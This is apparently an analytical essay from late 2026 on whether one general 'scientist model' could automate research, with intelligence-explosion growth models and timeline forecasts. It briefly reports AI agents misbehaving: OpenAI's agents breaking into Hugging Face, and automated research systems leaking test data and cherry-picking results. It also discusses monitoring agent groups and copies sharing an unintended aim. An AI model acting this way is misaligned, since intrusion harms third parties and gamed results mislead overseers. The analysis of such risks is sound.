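AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, shows how much a model built for one science can achieve, but it had advantages that many fields lack. Channing and Ghosh (2025) noted in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that AlphaFold could learn from millions of protein sequences, and that a recurring contest gave researchers a clearly defined problem and a consistent way to score their answers. A typical cancer study, by contrast, might measure 10,000 genes in only 100 patients.

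Scarce data are at least as serious a problem for a specialised model as for a general one. A network trained only on those 100 patients has very little to learn from, while a general model may have learned something useful from other data. Channing and Ghosh, who work at Hugging Face, wanted researchers to build foundation models that combined knowledge from biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. They objected to the idea of an autonomous "AI scientist" partly because science should increase human understanding as well as produce solutions. That is a reasonable view of what science is for, but it doesn't show that a single model couldn't make discoveries.

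They also wrote that general-purpose models do not necessarily help with understanding a specific science. If true, this would matter a great deal for the scientist model, but they made the claim in the caption to a borrowed figure, and their only evidence was one experiment about planets.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) describes a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, that was trained to predict the movement of planets and did so very accurately. The researchers then tested whether it had learned Newton's mechanics or only the shapes of orbits, which Kepler had described before Newton explained them. When they trained the model further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. A separate test of how the model extrapolated also showed little sign that it relied on the quantities in Newton's theory.

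The experiment shows that a model can predict extremely well without learning the laws behind what it predicts. Vafa and colleagues used a specialist model trained on orbits. Its failure to learn those laws is a warning to people who build models for one science, but it is weak evidence about a general model whose training included physics textbooks.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigated why the forces did not appear even with training data of 20 billion tokens, the small units into which a model's data are divided. It pointed to inductive biases, the assumptions built into a model or its training that lead it to prefer some patterns over others. Specialised models may therefore have an advantage, because their developers can choose assumptions that suit one science.

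*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes the common inference that automating AI research would soon lead to superintelligence across all domains. If Reed is right, a model's skill at improving AI may be weak evidence of its skill in immunology.

A general model can, however, use specialised ones. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes how this usually works in AI agents. The language model writes a request for a tool, and ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text in front of the model. The model then continues from there, repeating the cycle until the task is finished. The tool could be a search engine, a simulation or a protein-structure predictor.

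A scientist model can therefore leave predicting protein structures to a tool, but it may have difficulty determining how reliable the tool's answer is. If the planet model were used as a tool, it would return very accurate positions but nonsensical forces, and the scientist model would have to identify which output was reliable.

### Four meanings of "single"

A general model with a collection of specialised tools is one system in some respects and many in others. Much of the disagreement comes from using "one" for four different things:

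- **One set of weights.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained network, and a developer can store them in a file.
- **One agent with one goal.** Everything the system does serves the same aim.
- **One owner.** A single company or government has the system.
- **One point of control.** Someone can stop, restrict or change every copy from one place.

A scientist model needs only one set of weights. Drexler's strongest objections are to the single agent, which is a different matter.

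Suppose a company uses 1,000 agents, all running on the same base model, to look for an antiviral drug. Of these, 300 read the literature and propose ways to attack the virus, 400 simulate how molecules bind to it, 200 design laboratory tests, 99 look for mistakes, and one coordinates the rest. The agents differ only in their instructions and in what the company lets them use.

The copies clearly share one set of weights. If the company keeps the weights to itself and runs every copy on its own servers, there is also one owner and one point of control. It is much less clear whether the copies are one agent with one goal. The 99 critics try to defeat proposals that other copies try to advance, but the whole group could still act as a single agent, as a corporation can when its accountants and engineers do different work. Training may also have given every copy the same underlying aim, whatever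 its current role.

Changing the arrangement can remove one kind of unity while leaving others in place.

| Arrangement | One set of weights? | One goal? | One owner? | One point of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company runs all 1,000 copies | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| It trains 200 of them further in virology | No, two closely related sets | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| It rents 100 copies to each of ten rival laboratories | Yes | Not in their assignments | Yes, of the model | Yes, if it can still shut them off |
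| It publishes the weights | Yes, until users change them | Not in their assignments | No | No |
| It builds 1,000 specialists from scratch instead | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

The company in the last row has something close to Drexler's services, but it owns and controls them as completely as the company in the first row controls its copies.

### What depends on the answer

Critics that share weights are more likely to make the same errors. Suppose each critic has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. If three critics make independent errors, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If they always miss the same flaws, the chance is still 10%, and the two extra critics don't reduce it.

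Copies of one model will usually fall somewhere in between. Let *s* be the proportion of flaws that every copy misses because of a common blind spot, and let *q* be the chance that a copy misses any other flaw, independently of the rest. The chance that *k* critics all miss a flaw is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*ᵏ.

If *s* is 5%, even a million critics will miss at least 5% of the flaws.

The blind spots could be ordinary scientific mistakes. Channing and Ghosh cited work by Luo and colleagues, who found that automated research systems sometimes chose unsuitable benchmarks, let test data leak into training or selected results after seeing them. People who check only the final paper may overlook these faults. A fault in the base model could affect a thousand projects at once, and copies of the model might also share an unintended aim.

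Drexler suggested giving copies different training and instructions to make them more diverse. Instructions alone don't change the weights, and further training may not remove a fault the original model had. Shared weights also have some advantages. A developer who finds a shared fault can correct it once and replace every copy. Tomašev and colleagues also thought that agents copied from one base model might have fewer conflicting aims.

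Someone who steals the weights of a scientist model gets its trained skills in every field, whereas someone who steals one of Drexler's services might get a good protein predictor and nothing for metallurgy. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies, and any separate tools, private data and laboratories that the original owner used.

The number of models is a poor guide to how many companies will have them. Drexler thought that automated research could be either highly centralised or widely spread. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* expected only a few companies to supply foundation models, because training was expensive and a company that used a hundredth of the leader's computation would have almost no customers. But even a very expensive model can have many holders if its developer publishes the weights.

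A single base model seems easiest to test, since a developer or regulator can examine it before release. But a test of one copy may miss what 1,000 copies can do together with tools and a good coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the example of a financial report that none of the agents involved could have produced alone. One agent finds the news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a coordinator assembles the result.

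In the extreme case, which Tomašev and colleagues called "patchwork AGI", general intelligence first appears in a network of agents that each lack it. There might be no clear moment when it arrives, because the network's abilities could grow gradually. They could also jump if someone introduced better software for dividing up the work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore proposed monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents could do, how quickly new combinations of agents produced new abilities, and whether stable groups with heavy communication were forming. A company with a scientist model would need similar monitoring, because a better coordinator could make its 1,000 copies much more capable even if the model's weights stayed the same.

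## How close AI is in December 2026

AI handles much more of the research loop in some fields than in others. It handles the most in mathematics, where research needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof.

### Two famous problems

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Some forecasters had until recently expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. In October Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

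The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at the negative even numbers, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every other zero has a real part of exactly one half. The zeros determine how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from a smooth estimate. If Riemann was right, the difference is never much larger than the square root of *x*.

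Alpöge did a lot of the thinking. Since he was a student, he had prepared for this problem by learning every tool he thought might help. In a note quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), he described noticing two very different ideas at work together in a simplified setting. He then steered the work towards a similar setting for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

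IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested, for example, how long the proof's chain of theta lifts should be. Theta lifts turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge acknowledged that he had not mastered some of the mathematics in his own proof. He probably could not have finished it without Claude, but it is much less clear whether Claude would have found the approach without him.

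The proof is a file of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic logical axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof after running several independent checkers on it. They also certified that the file states the Riemann hypothesis correctly, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This matters because a valid proof of a different statement would not settle the hypothesis.

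People contributed less to the next result. On 2 December Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which is about linear operators, the infinite-dimensional counterparts of matrices. A square matrix of complex numbers always has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales. If the matrix is at least two by two, the multiples of that vector form a smaller space that the matrix maps into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable Hilbert space also has a closed subspace that it maps into itself, other than zero and the whole space.

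An internal Claude model proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing a bounded operator on a Hilbert space with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation, according to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026). The audit ran the formal proof through three separate checkers. It also confirmed that the proof was about Hilbert spaces, not just the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

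### Hundreds of problems at once

OpenAI had already tried AI on thousands of problems, a broader test than two successes, which could be lucky choices. On 6 October it released solutions to 372 long-standing problems in fields including algebra, geometry, probability and logic. In September the same unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported.

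The model solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, or about 9%. OpenAI usually gave the model a single prompt, which told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. Each solution took about three hours of computation on average, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Only 127 of the solutions came with code that a computer could check. OpenAI did not publish a list of the problems the model failed to solve, which would have shown whether the failures clustered in particular areas.

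Several of the results are in theoretical computer science. One is a new method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps. For very large matrices, the best method known before October took about *n*^2.37 steps, and the new one takes about *n*^2.25. Computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, particularly when training and running AI, but nobody had found a case in which the new method would be faster in practice. Another result broke a barrier in multiplying whole numbers that most experts had expected to be permanent.

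The release also included a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, about six weeks before Alpöge's full proof. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros off the critical line only in a region that narrowed further up the complex plane, whereas the model ruled them out in a strip of constant width. According to a Proof of Atlas ranking cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's model had solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

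People chose all of these problems, and OpenAI asked its model only for solutions, so the results are almost no evidence of whether the models could choose good problems themselves.

Many mathematicians care more about the choice of problems. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues later signed it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* makes a similar argument about conjectures. It argues that mathematicians develop taste and come up with new problems by struggling with old ones, so if AI removes the struggle, they may stop finding good problems.

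A model with good taste could replenish the supply itself, but mathematicians disagree about whether to expect one. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 of them at a congress in July. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was about to join OpenAI's safety team, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at mathematicians' current work very shortly. A fair number of the others had found AI helpful only in limited ways and thought it would complement human talent. Results since then, in the autumn, have favoured Tsimerman's view.

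### The research intern

AI research is the next most automated field, and OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures about its own. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern is not autonomous in the sense that a scientist model must be, because someone else decides what it works on.

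OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI still intends people to supervise it.

The company also sorted its agents' output by stage of research, using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI. The stages are deciding what to do, designing it, building it, running it, analysing the results and communicating them. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August their output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring running experiments. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding sessions to concentrate on other improvements.

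High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI measured this in tokens, which may understate the agents' influence, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so the agents probably do little of the high-level planning.

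People also step in while the agents are working. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. More than half of those that agents completed successfully over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. This is hard to reconcile with a very strong reading of "intern". If agents usually need help with a day's work, they probably need it with several days' work too.

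Success rates rose between January and July in several of the groups. Another AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. If those cases failed more often than the rest, the published rates are too high.

The most widely repeated figure was that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, the ratio was below one. Kahn reported the new figure as three days of research "output" for each human day, but it measures how long agents ran, not how much they produced.

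The number of agent-workdays can fall when agents improve and rise when they waste more time. Suppose a researcher asks ten agents to fix the same fault, each works for eight hours, and the researcher keeps only the best fix. This adds ten agent-workdays. If OpenAI then releases a model that fixes the fault in an hour on the first attempt, the same result adds only an eighth of an agent-workday.

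OpenAI pointed out that as agents take over some tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the ones that are hardest to automate, and these increasingly limit the pace of research. Its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so the increase can't be attributed to AI agents alone.

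In an experiment by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering for two machine learning papers but made no substantial progress on the central questions, which suggests a similar division of labour. The agents had been given those questions, so choosing a problem is not the only part of AI research that has been difficult to automate.

### In the laboratory

Checking a proof can't settle most questions in biology, chemistry or materials science. Defector's article argues that physics is to some degree "AI-proof" because experiments have to decide between theories that are equally possible on paper. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. But one failure on a problem that physicists have failed to solve for generations is very weak evidence. The need for experiments also doesn't rule out a scientist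 model, which may direct technicians or robots to run them.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported an experiment that came fairly close to this. They connected the model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked it to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses cells' protein-making machinery without keeping the cells alive. GPT-5 designed a batch of recipes, the laboratory mixed and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the protein cost 40% less to make than with the previous best method.

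GPT-5 handled several steps in a row, including deciding what to try next. But people chose the problem, which had an unusually convenient measure of success, the cost of a gram of protein. They also prepared and loaded the chemicals. The speed of the work also depended on the laboratory, because the model could not plan a new round until the equipment had finished the last one. The companies tested only one protein, so the recipes may not work as well for others.

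In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, gave AI a more open question. It asked Robin, a system of AI agents, to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. It then suggested drugs that might do this, and human researchers tested them on cells. One of the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Robin next proposed an experiment to find out how the drug worked, and after researchers carried it out, Robin analysed the data.

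Robin covered more of the loop than GPT-5 did at Ginkgo because it came up with the hypothesis, but people picked the disease and did all the physical work. The result was a long way from a treatment. An effect on cells in a dish often disappears in patients, and only clinical trials, which usually take years, can show whether it holds up.

In materials science, an automated laboratory can carry out experiments successfully but misinterpret the results. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make 58 compounds that computers had predicted. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from X-ray measurements. The laboratory reported making 41 of the compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. The software had misidentified many of the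 products, which were probably known compounds with atoms arranged less neatly than predicted.

All three experiments used older AI than the models that solved the mathematical problems this autumn. Newer models would probably read an X-ray pattern more carefully, but they would still have to wait for furnaces, cell cultures and patients. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that AI increasingly directs robots in scientific laboratories, as Kahn reported, so people may also do a smaller share of the physical work.

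### Forecasts for 2027

In November, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecast in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The project defines this roughly as the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

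They also gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. Cotra now uses essentially the same milestone, and it is the more relevant of the two here because it isn't limited to AI research.

Lifland and colleagues' most important evidence came from METR, which had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

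METR was far from certain, and said that any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. With the same 80% share, the part due to AI would be about 1.2 to 2.4 times, which ranges from a useful improvement to more than doubling the speed of progress.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn this and other evidence into dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| What they projected | Forecast date |
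|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up in software research for each point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
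| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods are not independent. If METR's estimate is too high, the straight-line projection of research taste and the full model will both give dates that are too early. The staff estimates could also be too optimistic, because people struggle to judge how long a task would have taken without help.

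The full model had also just failed badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged this and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion. Keeping only the runs that match the new evidence is sensible if the model is basically right and a few of its settings were wrong, but it won't fix a model that is basically wrong.

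The project's earlier forecasts moved in both directions. When it revised its dates at the end of 2025, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and gave a new date of "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows that by April 2026 he had moved his estimate for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

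In August the forecasters also changed how they estimated that date. They had relied on METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks that AI could do, but nobody knew what task length would correspond to an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to start from how much AI speeds up software engineers. They estimated how long *u* − 1 takes to double, where *u* is that speed-up, and extended the trend. If engineers with AI work 1.5 times as fast, *u* − 1 is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, and the engineers work five times as fast. A small error in the doubling time therefore becomes a large error in the forecast.

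Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the AI Futures Project's timelines are too short. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. He also asks why METR's report changed so many minds when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress for months.

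The two forecasts, "likely" and "a little under 50%", may differ by only 10 or 20 percentage points, and a year without a superhuman AI researcher would not refute either. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about how confident to be, because the project's central date has moved by years in both directions within twelve months. But he and the project agree that such a system could plausibly arrive next year, before OpenAI's target of March 2028.

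Both forecasts could also be too early if companies slow down. OpenAI stopped some training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. Restricting one model may therefore delay research much less than the fall in chips suggests.

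### Which conditions AI meets

Applied to this evidence, the five conditions give a mixed result.

| Condition | December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained model | Met | One OpenAI model solved 372 problems across mathematics |
| Many fields | Partly met | Results are very strong in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and much narrower in laboratory science |
| Whole research loop | Partly met | People choose nearly all the problems and make the main judgements about results |
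| Autonomous at the frontier | Met for set problems in mathematics, partly met elsewhere | Agents at OpenAI often need help with tasks that would take a person less than a day |
| Learns new fields | Partly met | General models can work in several fields, but have reached the frontier in few of them |

The most important gap is that AI cannot yet carry out the whole research loop. In both OpenAI's figures and the laboratory experiments, people pick the question and AI does a growing share of the work that follows. In mathematics, AI now sometimes does all the work between the question and the proof. Most scientists, however, have to find a question that is worth answering and feasible to answer.

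Breadth is harder to assess, because a model works on algebra and probability in much the same way, by writing proofs. The Ginkgo experiment helps because GPT-5 is a general model, not one built for protein synthesis. But GPT-5 improved a known process, which is a more modest achievement than answering a question that immunologists had failed to answer for decades.

On the public evidence, AI in December 2026 is not a scientist model, though it is much closer than it was a year ago. Anthropic and OpenAI both used unreleased models for some of their best mathematical results, so their private systems may be closer still. A convincing demonstration would require one model to choose its own question in a laboratory science, direct the experiments and reach a result that experts considered new and valuable. The model would then have to do the same in an unrelated field, with people supplying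 only money, equipment and skilled manual work.

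## How one model could speed up research, and what could hold it back

In Cotra's story, copies of a scientist model increase the supply of top research talent so much that decades of innovation happen in months. The argument for expecting this is that research is short of skilled minds, a company can copy a trained model and run the copies fast, and the copies' discoveries lead to more and better copies, so progress keeps speeding up. That acceleration doesn't automatically follow, because research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas and because it needs more than thinking.

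### From scarce minds to a million copies

Computers had not already set off this kind of growth, Karnofsky argued, because they couldn't do everything needed to have new ideas and get themselves copied more efficiently, so people had to do the rest. PASTA could do all of it, and could also copy itself for a single task and run the copies at different speeds.

Skilled minds are clearly one limit on research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, pointed out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if the field had a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. It is less certain that ten times as many researchers, or researchers working ten times as fast, would speed up progress as dramatically. A restaurant that went from ten cooks to a hundred wouldn't serve ten times as many meals from the same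 kitchen.

The number of copies a company could run depends on how much computation it used for training. As a rule of thumb, training a network with *N* parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes about 6*N* arithmetic operations per token of data, and running it takes about 2*N* per token produced. Training takes about three times as much because the chips must run each token through the network and then work backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter.

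Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. If the training run lasts *T* seconds, the chips perform 6*ND*/*T* operations a second. When the company switches the same chips to running the finished model, they can produce

(6*ND*/*T*) ÷ 2*N* = 3*D*/*T* tokens a second.

The size of the model cancels out. If *D* is 30 trillion tokens and *T* is 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips can produce about 10 million tokens a second. That is enough to run a million copies around the clock at 10 tokens a second each, roughly three times as fast as people talk.

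This is a rough figure. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, because they spend much of the time fetching numbers from memory. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning and the compute needed to read long documents. And it assumes the company uses every training chip to run copies, leaving none for customers, experiments or training the next model.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the number of copies at probably hundreds of thousands for the leading models of the time, and expected many millions within a few years. Under the formula, the number rises because developers usually train larger models on more tokens without making the training run proportionally longer.

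Chan and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. They estimated that OpenAI alone could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. AI agents had used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so the team counted 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. At the same rate, the million copies in the example above would do the work of about 1.8 million people, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

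Both calculations rest on a weak assumption, that a copy is as productive as a researcher. An agent can produce 500,000 tokens in a day without making as much progress as a researcher would. Eth and Davidson considered that the first system able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand experts, and a million copies as much as a few hundred. Eth and Davidson expected the required thinking time to fall soon afterwards. A scientist model therefore might not provide a huge workforce on its first day, but one could follow if the model became efficient enough.

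### Recursive self-improvement

The third step, in which AI's discoveries lead to more and better AI, is what most people mean by recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes it as a chain in which each AI creates the next. He includes both an AI that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. Partial examples already exist, such as AI that writes code for its successors. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds two other routes, one through data and one through groups of AIs that divide the work and specialise.

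People use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost everything since the dawn of humanity. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Neither meaning implies that progress accelerates. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues pointed out that an explosion might not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

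Economists describe this contest with a growth equation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^φ.

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. Existing software can help, but it also means that someone has already found the easy improvements.

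Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *L*^λ × *A*^(φ−1). If the number of human researchers stays the same and φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. This is the usual situation in science, where a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that labour grows in step with the technology, so that *L* = *kA* for some constant *k*. This would happen if, for example, software that was twice as efficient let a company run twice as many copies. The growth rate becomes

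*k*^λ × *A*^(λ+φ−1).

If λ + φ is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and growth accelerates as the technology improves. If the sum is 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If it is less than 1, growth slows, even though AI is still building better AI. With λ at 0.8 and φ at 0.4, for example, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 15%. If λ stays at 0.8 but φ is 0, each doubling lowers it by about 13%.

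Eth and Davidson illustrated the same contest with imaginary AIs that write papers. At first, one AI writes one paper a month, and after two papers the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take two, three and four and a half months, and progress fizzles out. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the one before, the first takes two months, the second one and a half, and the third just over one. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The number of AIs would then become infinite after eight months, which is impossible, so the example must leave something out.

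### Estimates of a software intelligence explosion

Eth and Davidson asked whether better software alone could keep this going on a fixed number of chips, a scenario they called a software intelligence explosion. A company can use new software almost immediately, but more and better chips require factories that take years to build.

They measured the contest with a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the growth equation, *r* = λ/(1 − φ), so for φ below 1, *r* > 1 is the same as λ + φ > 1. *r* is useful because researchers can estimate it from past data, while people still do the research.

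Epoch AI had done this for computer vision, with a central estimate of 1.4 for *r* and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson then adjusted for the rapid growth in researchers' computing power during those years and settled on a range of roughly 0.5 to 2. They called an explosion "at least decently likely" if AI automated all AI research, chips were held constant and nobody deliberately slowed things down. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later built a fuller model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which also accounts for limits on how good software can get and for diminishing returns to parallel work.

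Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, used estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill to calculate how fast an explosion might go. Ho and Whitfill had found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Their average estimates were 1.40 for λ and −0.01 for φ, which add up to 1.39. At those values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

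This timetable calls for caution, partly because the 90% intervals for *r* are very wide, and two of the three extend below 1, where progress fizzles. The λ of 1.40 is also strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would much more than double their progress. Most economists expect some duplication of effort and so put λ at 1 or below. Setting λ to 1 while keeping *r* the same would lengthen the 17 months to about 23, which is still very fast, so the uncertainty about *r* matters much more.

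Chan and colleagues also acknowledged that these estimates of *r* measure the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, whereas the number of copies depends on the computation needed to run one. Training and running efficiency may not improve together. The assumption that labour grows in step with *A* is also harder to defend for improvements in the models' ability than for reductions in the computation they need, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a somewhat better researcher is worth.

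*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds a model around that objection. In the simple growth equation, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli found this implausible, so he separated capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. In this model, an explosion requires a return above 1 on both, because efficiency gains alone eventually leave research limited by the tasks AI can't do, and capability gains alone spread the same computing power across more tasks.

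Using recent trends, he estimated a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide intervals. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where it was slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

Tadepalli's 49% covers slow accelerations as well as fast ones, because his definition requires growth to accelerate without limit in the model but sets no minimum speed. If *r* were 1.07, each doubling would take about 96% as long as the one before. If the first took six months, more than five years would pass before the doubling time fell to three months. This would count as a software intelligence explosion, but it would be far slower than decades of innovation in months. Tadepalli also left out any shortage of computing power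 for experiments or training, so his figure is too high if either turns out to be a serious limit.

Cunningham and colleagues asked instead whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose a new model scores one point higher and this raises research effort by a fraction *x*. By their figures, software efficiency would then rise by about the same fraction, which would raise the index by about 6.5*x* points. The loop sustains itself only if this gain is larger than the original one point, so *x* must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

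They compared this with the Claude models. Between February 2025 and the middle of 2026, the index rose by 16 points, and staff at Anthropic came to report that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly, that gain is 9% a point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues thought the staff had probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure would be lower still. But they also thought the effect of each point was increasing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been 19% a point. The average over the whole period therefore doesn't rule out that the loop has recently become strong enough.

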